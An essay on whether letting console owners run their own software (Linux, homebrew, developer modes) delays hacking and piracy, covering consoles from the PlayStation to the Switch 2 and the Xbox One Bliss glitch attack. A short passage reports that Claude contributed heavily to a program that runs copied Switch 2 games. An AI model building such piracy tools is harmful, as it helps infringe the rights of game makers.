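Somebody who wants a challenge doesn't need to hurt the maker. Bad Update appeared long after the Xbox 360 had lost most of its commercial importance, and the person who found the flaw told Microsoft about it. A company can encourage that behaviour by making flaws easy to report and by not suing the people who report them. This is closer to Steil's advice about talking to hackers than to his advice about Linux.

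### The Copyright Office's view

American law generally forbids people to break a console's lock, even on a machine they own. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and in 2012 it refused the EFF's request for a homebrew exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office found that breaking a console's lock was "inextricably linked to" piracy, even when the person doing it had a good purpose. One of its examples was multiMAN, a PlayStation 3 backup program that the EFF had offered as useful homebrew. Console makers showed that people used it to decrypt and copy games. The Office also relied on Sony's account that, after the PlayStation 3's keys were published in 2011, illegal copies rose at once, sales of legitimate games fell sharply, and homebrew development did not increase.

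Two years earlier, the Office had allowed owners to break the locks on their phones. It treated consoles differently partly because Apple had only speculated about piracy, whereas the console makers had documents. It also thought Apple was mainly protecting a business model, while the console makers were protecting the games as well.

The Office saw little need for the exemption either. Sony counted ten or fewer active homebrew developers for the PlayStation 3, and hobbyists could run Linux on more than 4,000 other devices. These figures came from parties with an interest in the result, but the EFF had the burden of proof and supplied few numbers of its own.

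Sony removed OtherOS nine months before Hotz published the master key. In Sony's account, as the Office summarised it, hackers broke in through OtherOS and one of them published the keys before Sony decided that it had to remove the feature. The mistake doesn't affect the finding that people used the keys for piracy, but it makes OtherOS look responsible for a leak that happened after Sony had removed it.

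Steil and the Office largely agreed about the hackers. The Office accepted that an attack could begin with a lawful purpose and that piracy followed anyway. Steil concluded that makers should remove the lawful reason to attack, while the Office decided against giving people legal permission to attack. A maker could accept both conclusions by offering Linux itself and still relying on the law against attacks.

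Later rulemakings have changed little for homebrew. The Office refused a console exemption again in 2015, finding that the evidence was not materially different. In 2021 it recommended letting owners repair their consoles' optical drives, which Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, called a victory. According to a summary by the law firm Finnegan, the 2024 exemptions let people break locks to run other software on phones, tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, but not consoles.

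People who want to preserve old games have had mixed results seeking copyright exemptions. An existing exemption covers some games that no longer work because the publisher has shut down a server. In a 2026 petition to renew it, Dan Elkins wrote that owners were still losing access to games they had bought. But in October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office refused a further exemption for preservation. The games industry's trade group welcomed the decision in a statement quoted in infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024). In this record, preservationists ask for permission, and there is no sign that they made any of the major breaks.

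The next decisions will take effect in October 2027. According to *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again in full. It is also taking comments on ten classes of proposals, and the first comments are due on 7 December 2026.

### Few users, fewer attackers

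The number of people who had used OtherOS, fewer than 2,000, mattered to the Copyright Office because the Office had to decide how many people the law was inconveniencing. That number and the Homebrew Channel's million users matter very little to a console's security, because nearly all of these people were using the work of a small group.

The key quantity is the share of skilled effort that comes from people who would stop if the maker gave them what they wanted. Steil's table allows a very rough estimate of this share. Hobbyists made the first hack on five of the six listed consoles without official Linux, and the exception was the Xbox 360's disc drive. In the earlier worked example, a group's chance of making the first break equals its share *s* of the total rate. Five out of six would put the hobbyists' share at about 83 percent, so the remaining attackers would have to become six times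 as effective before permitting Linux did any harm.

But this assumes that every hobbyist would stop. If official Linux satisfied only half of that effort, *s* would fall to about 42 percent, and an opening that made everyone else 70 percent more effective would cancel the benefit. Six consoles are also a small sample, chosen by someone arguing for Linux. John would have disputed most of the motives. The share has probably fallen since 2010, because hobbyists now compete with groups like Team Xecuter that can pay people to look for flaws.

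## Do consoles that permit homebrew stay unbroken longer?

If hobbyists do most of the early work of breaking consoles and stop once a maker gives them what they want, consoles that officially permit homebrew should have stayed unbroken longer than the others. The table compares fourteen consoles. Each interval runs from the console's first day of sale in any country to the first public method of breaking it, rounded to the nearest month.

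| Console | On sale | Official outlet and its limits | First break | First copied games | Reported motive for the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | December 1994 | Net Yaroze (1996): a separate, expensive model | by 1997 | by 1997 | copied games |
| PlayStation 2 | March 2000 | Yabasic (2000): simple programs, Europe only; Linux kit (2002): extra hardware needed | by 2001 | by 2001 | copied games |
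| GameCube | September 2001 | none | 12 months | later | homebrew |
| Xbox | November 2001 | none | 4 to 9 months | 2002 | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation Portable (PSP) | December 2004 | none | 2 months | 2005 | homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | XNA (December 2006): confined games, yearly fee | 15 months | 2006 | Linux, homebrew |
| Wii | November 2006 | none | 1 to 13 months | 2007 | Linux, homebrew |
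| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | OtherOS (to April 2010): restricted graphics | 38 months | 45 months | the challenge |
| PlayStation Vita | December 2011 | PlayStation Mobile (2012 to 2015): confined programs | 42 months | 2016 | homebrew |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | none | 25 months | about 2018 | Linux |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | developer mode: no retail games | 2026 | unclear | security research |
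| Switch | March 2017 | none at first | 14 months | 2018 | homebrew |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | none | 23 months | by 2025 | unclear |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | SmileBASIC 4: programs in BASIC only | 17 months | 18 months | homebrew, altered games |

Several of these figures are uncertain. Those for the GameCube, Xbox, PSP and Wii come mainly from Steil's list in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, which gives launch years and rounded intervals but no dates. He dates the PlayStation 2's launch to 1999, when Sony had announced the console but not yet sold any. His four-month interval for the Xbox would end in March 2002, but he also says that work on Xbox Linux began that May and took another three months to show results, so he must have been counting to some earlier step.

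His figure of one month for the Wii is also hard to reconcile with his remark that one of its hackers explained the attack at the December 2007 congress, 13 months after launch. The Wii's protection was very similar to the GameCube's, so perhaps an old method still worked. In *Hacking the PS Vita*, Lu (2015) recalls that the PSP's first firmware ran unsigned code "without any hacks"; if so, the two months given for the PSP is the time people took to notice this.

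Sources imply different dates for the first break of the PlayStation 5. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, wrote in September that somebody might "finally" break it, six years after launch. But Engadget's *There’s an apparent PS5 jailbreak, but only for old firmware* reported that a hacker called SpecterDev had published an exploit in October 2022. That exploit was still a break, although most owners could not use it because it worked only on firmware at least a year old, and only about a third of the time.

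The table appears to support Steil. Apart from the Xbox One, the PlayStation 3 and the Vita lasted longest before they were first broken, and both let owners run their own programs. Consoles that did not allow this lasted at most 25 months.

The order of events also fits his account. A member of fail0verflow wrote in *The future of console homebrew (and a shot of Espresso)* that hackers first broke every console after the PlayStation 2 to run homebrew, and that piracy came later. He excluded disc-drive hacks, which matters a lot for the Xbox 360. With that exclusion, homebrew also came before piracy on the later consoles in the table, by about two years on the PlayStation 4 and 34 days on the Switch 2.

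### The Vita and PlayStation Mobile

The history of the Vita, Sony's second handheld console, looks similar to the PlayStation 3's. In 2012 Sony opened PlayStation Mobile, which let small developers write programs for the Vita and some Android phones. The programs ran in a sandbox, which isolated them from the rest of the system.

Yifan Lu, a hobbyist who wanted to run homebrew on the Vita, had no easy way to study it. Sony had stacked the memory on top of the processor, so he couldn't attach wires and record the traffic between them. PlayStation Mobile solved much of his problem by letting him run code in a sandbox. Attackers usually have to find a way to run any code at all, but Lu only had to escape the sandbox.

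Sony had built the sandbox from open-source software designed to protect web browser users from hostile programs. That software did not restrict the debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a program as it runs, because anybody who controls the debugger on a PC already controls the PC. On the Vita, Sony was trying to protect the console from developers, but it gave them the debugger. Lu used it to call functions that the sandbox denied to ordinary programs.

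PlayStation Mobile also had permission to create machine code while running, because it had to translate developers' programs for the Vita's processor. Lu used this permission to run his own code. He had done all this by September 2012, nine months after the Vita went on sale.

Lu then withheld the exploit for almost three years. *Rejuvenate* (Lu, 2015) gives three reasons. He was lazy, and nobody had yet written the tools that hobbyists would need to make homebrew for the Vita. He also thought PlayStation Mobile was a great platform for independent developers, and feared that publishing the exploit would ensure it "a death like OtherOS". In March 2015 Sony announced that it would close the platform's shop in July and stop authorising devices in September (Parreno, 2015, *PlayStation Mobile For Android And Vita To Close Completely*), and Lu published the exploit in June.

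So for 33 of the 42 months that the Vita counted as unbroken, one capable hacker had an exploit and kept it to himself. In a way this is better evidence for Steil than anything from the PlayStation 3, because the hacker was partly protecting an official outlet, PlayStation Mobile, and released the exploit when Sony withdrew it. But PlayStation Mobile hadn't stopped him from attacking the Vita. He spent months on the attack, and wanted native code because the sandbox made programs slower.

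PlayStation Mobile was also how attackers got into the Vita. In June 2015 it was still the only known way to run native code on the console, and Lu expected people to find a dozen more exploits in it before anyone reached the core of the operating system. Without PlayStation Mobile, the Vita might have stayed unbroken longer.

Sony limited the damage well. Lu's exploit could not run copied games because PlayStation Mobile had never needed to decrypt or start them, so Sony had not given it permission to. Lu and three other hackers released a much more convenient method, HENkaku, in July 2016, and copied games followed later that year.

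The Vita had other advantages against attackers. The abstract of *Viva la Vita Vida*, a Chaos Communication Congress talk by Lu and another hacker, describes the Vita's protections as groundbreaking for a popular device in 2012, and the Vita itself as a niche device that never matched its rivals' sales. Lu had hoped that others would build on his early work, but found the community mostly quiet.

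### Official Linux on the PlayStation 2

Sony had sold products for hobbyists since the first PlayStation. Net Yaroze was a black version of that console, priced at about $750, which owners connected to a PC to write games in C. It did not change what the millions of people with an ordinary grey PlayStation could do with theirs, and many of them fitted modchips to play copied games. This is a poor test of Steil's argument because so few people had the version that permitted homebrew.

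The PlayStation 2 is a better example. In Europe it came with a disc containing Yabasic, a version of the beginners' language BASIC. In 2002 Sony released a Linux kit internationally, with a hard disk, keyboard, mouse and network adapter. It let programmers use the console much as professional developers did. But the kit could read only PlayStation discs in the DVD drive, and games written with it did not run on an unmodified PlayStation 2 that lacked the kit.

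Modchips that ran copied games were on sale by 2001, before Europeans and Americans could buy the official Linux kit. The kit didn't end the trade. In October 2006 Sony sued a French company, Divineo, for $9 million over modchips supplied with HD Loader, a program that ran games copied to the hard disk. This refutes the strong version of the claim, that a console with official Linux stays safe.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that Linux hackers don't attack consoles that permit homebrew. Steil knew of none who attacked the PlayStation 2. Hobbyists did attack it, however, and in 2003 they published the Independence Exploit, which started homebrew from a memory card without a modchip. Others wrote their own loaders for newer versions of Linux, particularly after Sony stopped selling the Linux kit, whose American stocks had run out in 2003.

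The kit's limits probably explain some of this. It could satisfy someone who only wanted to use Linux, but people who wrote games could share them only with friends who had also bought kits.

### How much freedom is enough?

Microsoft tried to provide an outlet for homebrew with XNA, a set of tools for writing games in the language C#. From December 2006, hobbyists who paid about $99 a year could run their own XNA games on an ordinary Xbox 360. Hackers attacked the console anyway, which seems to count against Steil's argument.

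The dates make this less clear, because XNA seems to have come too late to remove the motive for either attack. Hackers altered the disc drive to run copied games earlier in 2006. Hackers published the hypervisor attack in February 2007, but Steil's figure of 12 months implies that they had found it by about November 2006, before XNA was available.

The 2009 attack is a fairer test, because hobbyists had been able to use XNA for well over two years by then. Hackers used factory-test connections on the circuit board to make homebrew practical on many consoles, and Domke still insisted in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that their motive was homebrew. XNA was evidently not enough for them. It confined programs to one language and one kind of sandbox, which ruled out Linux and made it hard to adapt existing emulators, programs that run games written for older machines.

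Each outlet lacked something a skilled hobbyist might want. OtherOS ran nearly any software but restricted access to the graphics chip. PlayStation Mobile gave programs access to graphics but limited what else they could do. The PlayStation 2 kit gave good access to the hardware, but its programs could reach almost no audience.

A console maker has reasons to limit what homebrew can do. If anyone could write a full-speed game and distribute it to every owner, publishers would have less reason to pay royalties. Giving programs access to more of the machine also exposes more of it to attackers. The maker may be unable to satisfy the best hackers completely without giving up much of what the console's security protects.

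### The PlayStation 4 lasted two years without Linux

Sony gave the PlayStation 4 no equivalent of OtherOS. Fail0verflow demonstrated Linux on it in December 2015, 25 months after launch. Hackaday's *32C3* (2015) noted that the version shown had no 3D acceleration. The group kept its exploit private, so 25 months is a little early as the date of a public break. However, other teams had also got into the core of the operating system.

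Strong security doesn't explain the delay, since Fail0verflow thought the console had "a very wide attack surface and mediocre isolation". Yet it stayed unbroken longer than every earlier console in the table that had no official outlet for homebrew. Copied games took about four years to appear, slightly longer than on the PlayStation 3. So a PlayStation could go that long without piracy even when Sony gave its owners no way to run Linux.

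Hackers seem to have been less interested in hardware so much like an ordinary PC's. In *The future of console homebrew*, written shortly before the PlayStation 4 went on sale, fail0verflow also pointed out how cheap open computers had become. A $25 Raspberry Pi was about as powerful as a Wii, at a tenth of the Wii's launch price. Hacking a console had been an attractive way to put a small computer under the television in 2006, but by 2013 people could buy a small computer instead.

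This fits part of Steil's theory, since a Raspberry Pi and OtherOS both let people run Linux without breaking a console. But the Raspberry Pi is an alternative to breaking any console, and it adds nothing to a console's attack surface. If cheap computers have already drawn most Linux users away from consoles, a console maker gains less from offering Linux today than Sony did in 2006.

The same post says the group reached most of the milestones needed to call Nintendo's Wii U hacked within 30 days of starting, around the console's launch in 2012. The group shared the results with about 31 trusted people, but none of them began work on a homebrew platform. It didn't publish, partly because its PlayStation 3 work had led to a lawsuit against it and had mostly helped pirates. A console can therefore look secure long after somebody has broken it, because the date of the first public method depends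 on whether hackers want to publish as well as on how hard the console is to break.

### The Switch and Switch 2

In April 2018, the hacking group fail0verflow released an exploit for Nintendo's Switch, along with a version of Linux. The exploit used a flaw in the start-up code of the console's Nvidia processor, and Nintendo could not repair that flaw on consoles it had already sold. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains that the group decided not to wait because the flaw was so obvious that several people had found it independently, and because "a certain piracy modchip team might make the first move".

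If Nintendo had offered Linux on the Switch, fail0verflow might have had less reason to look for the flaw, but the others would still have found it. The Switch also used a processor that Nvidia sold for other devices, so people could find flaws in it without being interested in Nintendo.

The Switch 2 went on sale on 5 June 2025 (iFixit, *Nintendo Switch 2*). Sammy Hajhamid, a security researcher, published the first exploit for it on 22 October 2026. He started from SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool that Nintendo let an outside company sell in its online shop. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that Nintendo removed the tool from sale because of the exploit, as it had done with an earlier SmileBASIC for its 3DS handheld in 2016.

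Three consoles in the table were first broken through a tool for running the owner's own programs: OtherOS on the PlayStation 3, PlayStation Mobile on the Vita and SmileBASIC on the Switch 2. Such tools can give attackers a way in, a drawback that Steil left out in 2005. The drawback may not be large on the Switch 2, though, because a modder quoted by Doolan said that the game *Civilization VII* also had an exploitable flaw. With either program, an attacker needed a second flaw, in the operating system, to get out of the program. Nintendo repaired the operating system flaw on 10 November, and the modder said homebrew could now do little more than the game it started from.

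The fix did not cover consoles that stayed on older firmware. On 25 November, GamesRadar+'s *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* reported that a hacker called Olmectron had released a program that converts copied games to run on a hacked Switch 2. The program was experimental and could permanently disable a console.

AI did much of the work in both cases. Hajhamid had help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude, Anthropic's model, contributed heavily to Olmectron's program. GamesRadar+ wrote that AI was dramatically speeding up attacks on consoles. Steil's argument depends on skilled attackers being scarce, so this weakens it for future consoles. Persuading a few experts to stay away protects a console less if many other people can now do what they did.

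### The PlayStation 5 and bug bounties

Sony pays people to report flaws in the PlayStation 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs. Bounties are another way to keep hackers from publishing flaws, and they don't require the maker to open the console to homebrew. The maker can also repair a flaw before attackers learn of it.

The first public PlayStation 5 exploit shows that a bounty can limit an attack without preventing it. Press Start (2022) traced the exploit to a flaw that a hacker called TheFloW had reported through the bounty platform HackerOne and disclosed on 21 September 2022. SpecterDev released the exploit within two weeks, but it worked only on old firmware. It could install copied games but not run them, according to TechSpot's *Modder jailbreaks PlayStation 5 using WebKit vulnerability*, so it didn't enable piracy.

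In 2026 the bounty scheme failed to keep a hacker quiet. Parreno reported that someone called Jordy had submitted two flaws and learned that other people had already reported them. Because he would not be paid, he announced that he would publish them. Sony had no obvious way to satisfy him by offering Linux, since he had missed out on money.

By then, hackers had made progress against the PS5's security in several ways. Around the start of the year, they had found secret keys used in the first stage of the start-up process. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* explained that Sony can't change these keys on existing consoles. By April, hackers had Linux running on consoles with very old firmware. The Relapse jailbreak followed in late September, and TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* said it could already run the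 latest games.

A new Linux loader also used Relapse, along with a hypervisor exploit. Sneddon (2026), in *PS5 Linux hack now supports (some) newer firmware versions*, reported that the loader worked on one fairly recent firmware version but that Sony's newest firmware blocked it. He thought the PlayStation 5 would never be a practical Linux gaming PC and that people ran Linux on it mostly because they could.

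On 20 October, Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, described a video of an apparent attack on the core of the newest operating system. By the next day Sony had issued another update, and Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, wrote that hackers were breaking new firmware nearly as fast as Sony could release it. The cycle was still going in early December, when GamesRadar+, in *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak*, doubted that the latest fixes had come in time.

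### The PlayStation 3 and the Xbox 360

The fairest single test of Steil's argument is to compare the PlayStation 3 with the Xbox 360. They came out a year apart, sold in large numbers and competed for the same buyers. According to the Chaos Communication Congress slides, both had a hypervisor, which the original Xbox and the Wii lacked. The PlayStation 3, which permitted Linux, stayed unbroken for 38 months, compared with 15 months for the Xbox 360, which did not.

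Other differences could explain some of this gap. The first Xbox 360 attack used a programming mistake in the hypervisor, while Hotz had to interfere with the PlayStation 3's memory electrically. That suggests the PlayStation 3's hypervisor was better written, or at least that nobody had found a mistake like Microsoft's. Fewer people knew how to program the Cell processor, and some of the best hackers were busy with the Wii.

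These explanations are hard to separate from Steil's because the Wii was easier to hack than the PlayStation 3, many more people owned one, and it didn't already run Linux. Any of these differences may have led hackers to choose it.

The gap also depends on which dates one uses to measure how long the PlayStation 3 stayed unbroken. This table gives the number of months between three possible start dates and three possible end dates.

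| Counting from | To Hotz's exploit (January 2010) | To PSJailbreak (August 2010) | To fail0verflow's talk (December 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2006 | 38 | 45 | 50 |
| Slim on sale, September 2009 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| Update 3.21, April 2010 | 2 months too early | 5 | 9 |

The familiar "four years" is the time from the PlayStation 3's launch to PSJailbreak or fail0verflow's talk. By that count, the console stayed unbroken longer than any other in the first table except the Vita and the Xbox One. Counted from the Slim's release to Hotz's hack, it lasted about as long as the original Xbox.

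The claim is about the difference between the time with Linux and the time without it, so no single cell is enough to answer the question. OtherOS was available on older consoles for nearly 41 months. In that time hackers broke the PS3 once, near the end, and that break did not enable piracy. Copied games were running on the console within five months of update 3.21, which removed OtherOS.

That could be a coincidence. If PSJailbreak had been equally likely to appear on any day between the PS3's launch and the day it did appear, it would have had about a 10 percent chance of appearing after update 3.21 and about a 26 percent chance of appearing after the Slim's release. Neither chance is very small, and Steil and fail0verflow chose which events to emphasise after they knew the dates.

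### What can fourteen consoles show?

Eleven consoles in the first table have a usable figure for the first break, excluding the PlayStation, the PlayStation 2 and the Xbox One. I count the Switch 2 as closed because Nintendo didn't make SmileBASIC. That leaves the PlayStation 3 and the Vita as the only two that permitted homebrew, and they stayed unbroken longest. If permission made no difference and the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 55, or about 2 percent.

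This evidence is much weaker than it looks. The PlayStation 3 made the argument famous, so it can't also serve as an independent test of it. Without it, the Vita ranks first of ten consoles, which would happen by chance one time in ten. And if we date the Vita's break to Lu's private success instead of his publication, its figure drops from 42 months to 9, below most of the closed consoles. That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because other hackers may also have kept quiet about breaking the closed consoles, as fail0verflow did with the Wii U.

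The cases aren't independent. Sony made both of the long-lasting consoles and had learned from attacks on the first when it designed the second. The same few people attack several of the consoles, and what they learn on one helps them with the next.

Single cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The PlayStation 2 shows that official Linux doesn't stop piracy, and the PlayStation 4 shows that a console can go four years without copied games even if it doesn't offer Linux. But these cases don't show how many months permitting homebrew would add, on average, before a console is broken, or whether it would add any.

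The closest thing to an experiment came in September 2009, when people were using older PlayStation 3s that could run Linux and new Slims that could not. If Linux protected a console, hackers should have broken the Slim first. But the two models ran nearly the same firmware, so a hacker who broke the Slim would break the older console too, and PSJailbreak worked on both. Any protection OtherOS gave the older consoles would therefore have lasted only until someone angry about the Slim's restrictions hacked it.

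## Did developer mode protect the Xbox One?

Microsoft let anyone with a retail Xbox One run homebrew on it, so hobbyists did not have the grievance they had with the closed PlayStation 3 Slim. The console went on sale in November 2013, and by the usual count nobody broke its security until March 2026. It lasted nearly four times as long as the PlayStation 3.

Huang had asked Microsoft for something similar in 2007, when he urged it to separate game protection from code signing. In his comment on bunnie studios, he explained that the Xbox 360 relied on a single core security module, so pirates could directly abuse an exploit written to run Linux. He added that hobbyists would eventually need two consoles, one with current firmware for online play and one with old firmware for homebrew.

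His group met the designer of the Xbox 360's security, and Domke met the console's developers, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Meets Xbox Hacker*. In bunniestudios' *Important Clarifications*, Huang wrote that they had told Microsoft that "locking out low-level code development" would never work. He believed that the company had listened and that its future devices might not lock out homebrew.

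It is hard to know how much credit Huang deserves for developer mode, which arrived nine years later and still didn't allow the low-level code he had asked for, including Linux. Microsoft had also started selling hobbyists limited access to the Xbox 360 before it met him.

### How developer mode works

An ordinary console can also start in developer mode. According to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*, the owner installs an app from the console's store, registers a developer account online and enters a code the app displays. The console then restarts in developer mode. Each account can activate only a limited number of consoles.

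Microsoft (2020) listed the app as free, but registering the account used to cost $19, according to a personal blog post, *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026). In a Hacker News forum thread about the 2026 hack, crtasm's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, one owner said that registration was now free but required personal identification.

Developer mode runs programs written for the Universal Windows Platform, Microsoft's system for apps that work on both PCs and consoles. It can run emulators, which were a large part of what people wanted from homebrew. Owners could also get a version of the original Xbox's popular homebrew media player from the regular store, without developer mode. But they couldn't install Linux, and some complained that their programs got less memory than games did.

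A console in developer mode can't start retail games or apps. This keeps the owner's code from running at the same time as a game, when it might copy the game or help someone cheat. The owner has to restart the console in normal mode to play again.

The restart matters because of the Xbox One's security design, which 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) describes in its summary of a talk by Microsoft engineer Tony Chen. The console checks its read-only system files when it starts, so a cold start returns it to a trusted state. It also makes each secret key available only during the startup stage that needs it, so a program that runs later can't read the key. A hypervisor keeps apps and games in separate operating systems. Apps run in SystemOS, and another system, HostOS, manages the rest.

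### Did Microsoft intend it as a deterrent?

Chen led the development of the Xbox One's security from 2011 to 2013, according to his Microsoft profile. In the abstract of his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), he credited the console's survival to the design of its hardware and software. Neither the abstract nor 3mdeb's summary mentions developer mode.

According to 3mdeb's summary, Chen's approach was to treat the console's owner as the attacker and trust nothing outside the main processor chip. Microsoft wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. At that price, someone who wanted free games might as well buy them. This was meant to discourage pirates, whereas Steil wanted to give hobbyists less reason to help pirates.

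One forum user recalled a Microsoft developer also making Steil's argument, saying in a talk that developer mode was a deliberate attempt to split hobbyists from pirates. The user didn't name the speaker and wasn't sure of the memory. Another user, in crtasm's thread, made the same argument and then linked to Chen's talk, but didn't attribute the argument to him.

Chen's emphasis on the lock is weak evidence against the forum users. He had moved to another team by 2014, before developer mode opened, so he would naturally talk about the part he had built. Even if Microsoft intended the mode as a deterrent, that would not show that it deterred anyone.

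Chen also counted the PlayStation 4 as uncracked after almost six years, but people had been running copied games on it since about 2018. If it had stayed uncracked, a console without a developer mode would have matched the Xbox One's record, and the mode would look unnecessary.

### The years before 2016

Microsoft opened the Xbox One's developer mode to the public in 2016, when the console had been on sale for more than two years. By then it had already held out against attackers longer than any console in the earlier comparison that had no official outlet for homebrew. The PlayStation 4 held out longest of those, at 25 months.

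The PlayStation 4 is the closest match to the Xbox One, because it went on sale in the same month and used similar hardware. When fail0verflow showed Linux running on the PlayStation 4 in December 2015, neither console let owners run homebrew. Developer mode therefore can't explain why the PlayStation 4 was hacked first.

The promise of developer mode might have had some effect, though, because hobbyists who believed it had a reason to wait. In July 2014, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was still committed to letting "developers and hobbyists" make games for the Xbox One (l33tdawg, 2014, *Microsoft reaffirms commitment to let retail Xbox One units to be used*).

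Some people began attacking the Xbox One within days of its launch. The timeline in ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* records that somebody had copied the contents of its flash memory by 25 November 2013. A month later, the modchip group Team Xecuter published a guide to reading and rewriting that memory. The timeline is a hobbyists' list and may be incomplete, but it has no entries between May 2014 and March 2017, which suggests that the early attackers got stuck or lost interest about two years before developer mode existed.

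### Attacks through developer mode

Activity picked up again after Microsoft opened developer mode, partly because it gave attackers a starting point. In June 2018 a group called Xbox One Research published an exploit that turned ordinary developer mode access into an administrator account in SystemOS. The group released another in November 2019, which Microsoft fixed ten days later. ConsoleMods Wiki lists a third, Artifice, which a hacker called Kudayasu later found in the console's remote login service.

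These hackers attacked the console even though they could already run their own programs. Steil's third premise, that people stop once they have a legitimate outlet, was evidently false for them.

However, none of the three exploits got beyond SystemOS. Hotz had used OtherOS to reach the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, and PlayStation Mobile had led to the first break of the Vita. Microsoft seems to have opened the Xbox One with much less harm to its security.

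If Steil is right, attacks should also rise when a maker takes away some of the freedom. One user in crtasm's thread claimed this had happened. The user wrote that Microsoft had begun "clamping down" on people who used developer mode only for emulators and homebrew, and added, "So here we are."

The comment gives no date or example, so we can't compare attacks before and after. Other people in the thread said that installing emulators was still easy, and one had activated the mode a few weeks earlier. If Microsoft did tighten the rules, it did nothing as drastic as removing OtherOS.

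### Was the Xbox One worth hacking?

Many people think that hackers had little reason to attack the Xbox One. 3DTested's *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* points out that most of its games are also on PC, often in better quality. Someone who wanted free copies could pirate the PC versions. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* mentions both the hardware and developer mode, but concludes that Microsoft's best defence was making a console that nobody cared enough about to hack.

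Unlike the developer mode explanation, this one applies from the first day and covers pirates, whom developer mode could never satisfy. There were some exceptions, such as improved versions of older Xbox games that, according to a user in crtasm's thread, PC owners could not play.

Modest sales are a less convincing reason. Woods writes in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* that the console did not do very well commercially. But Nintendo's Wii U sold poorly too, and fail0verflow got through most of its protection within 30 days of starting. Low sales mean fewer customers for a modchip, but they don't stop someone from attacking a console out of curiosity.

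Hackers who fail can also conveniently say that they never really tried. A participant in crtasm's thread called this a "cope argument" and proposed the Switch 2 as a test, predicting that the console, which was both popular and very well protected, would still be unbroken in 2035. Hajhamid broke it seven months later. This is one case, and AI had made the work easier, but it suggests that security that looks good on paper isn't enough to keep people out of a console they want to get into.

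Bug bounties don't explain much of the Xbox One's resistance to attack either. Attackers broke the PlayStation 5 despite Sony's bounty program, and the Xbox One's hardest remaining target was code that Microsoft could not change.

### Collateral Damage

In 2024 hackers published Collateral Damage, an exploit for the core of SystemOS. It worked on Xbox One and Xbox Series consoles running certain firmware versions. Because the flaw was in software, Microsoft could fix it with an update.

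One of the exploit's developers, landr0id, wrote in crtasm's thread that they didn't consider it a proper hack of the console, because it had not compromised HostOS. But it gave more access than they had expected. Other hackers found that they could read decrypted games from the part of the system that ran apps. A Minecraft fan in the same thread described using the exploit to copy the Xbox One edition of the game, which friends then got running on a PC.

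Developer mode could not have met that fan's wish, since it shuts out retail games altogether.

Collateral Damage probably counts as a break under the definition used for the other consoles, because it ran unsigned code outside the area Microsoft had opened. The first public exploit for the Vita was no more complete. If the break is dated to 2024, the Xbox One went unbroken for between ten and eleven years instead of over twelve, which is still by far the longest in the comparison.

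### Bliss

Markus Gaasedelen, the security researcher who presented the 2026 attack, targeted the boot ROM, the unchangeable code that starts the chain of checks. It contains only about 19 kilobytes of instructions, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and Microsoft had reviewed them extensively. Gaasedelen found no programming mistake to exploit, so he had to make the processor run the code incorrectly.

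He started in early 2024 and had never done this kind of attack before, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*. A voltage cut makes the processor skip the right instruction only if the timing is exact. Microsoft had therefore put 37 pauses of random length in the boot ROM, which made up about half of the instructions it executed. The company had also disabled the diagnostic signals that would show how far the console had got in booting.

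Gaasedelen's first success was turning those signals back on with a voltage cut. He then worked out a sequence of two cuts, which he named Bliss. The first makes the processor skip the step that switches on its memory protection. The second comes while the processor is copying data that Gaasedelen had altered in flash memory, and makes it run his code. Each cut works about once in a hundred tries, so both work together about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing took millions of restarts. He also used AI to write emulators of the boot ROM so he could rehearse attacks without more hardware.

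Bliss gives an attacker control before the console has checked anything. According to a report Schneier quotes, the attacker can run unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and access the processor that decrypts games. Microsoft can't fix Bliss with an update, but it works only on the original 2013 model. By the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on detectors for sudden voltage drops, and later models divide the security work between two processors.

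Gaasedelen told his audience that he wanted to "hunt dragons", according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived xbox one receives its first major hack* (2026). The abstract of his talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), presents "unhackable" as a challenge. KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked* also lists his practical aims of preservation, repair and keeping old consoles out of the rubbish. Each console accepts only its own disc drive, but Bliss could let owners fit a replacement. He said he no longer played games and had not done the work for piracy.

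Developer mode offered him nothing he wanted. It doesn't help repair a disc drive, and it doesn't make the boot ROM less interesting to someone who enjoys breaking difficult security.

Other people can repeat the attack with a cheap microcontroller, a few wires and some soldering, so hacking the 2013 console costs far less than Chen's $600. The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack currently succeeds within one to 30 minutes. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One years before the attack and had little to lose from it.

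### How much of the twelve years can developer mode explain?

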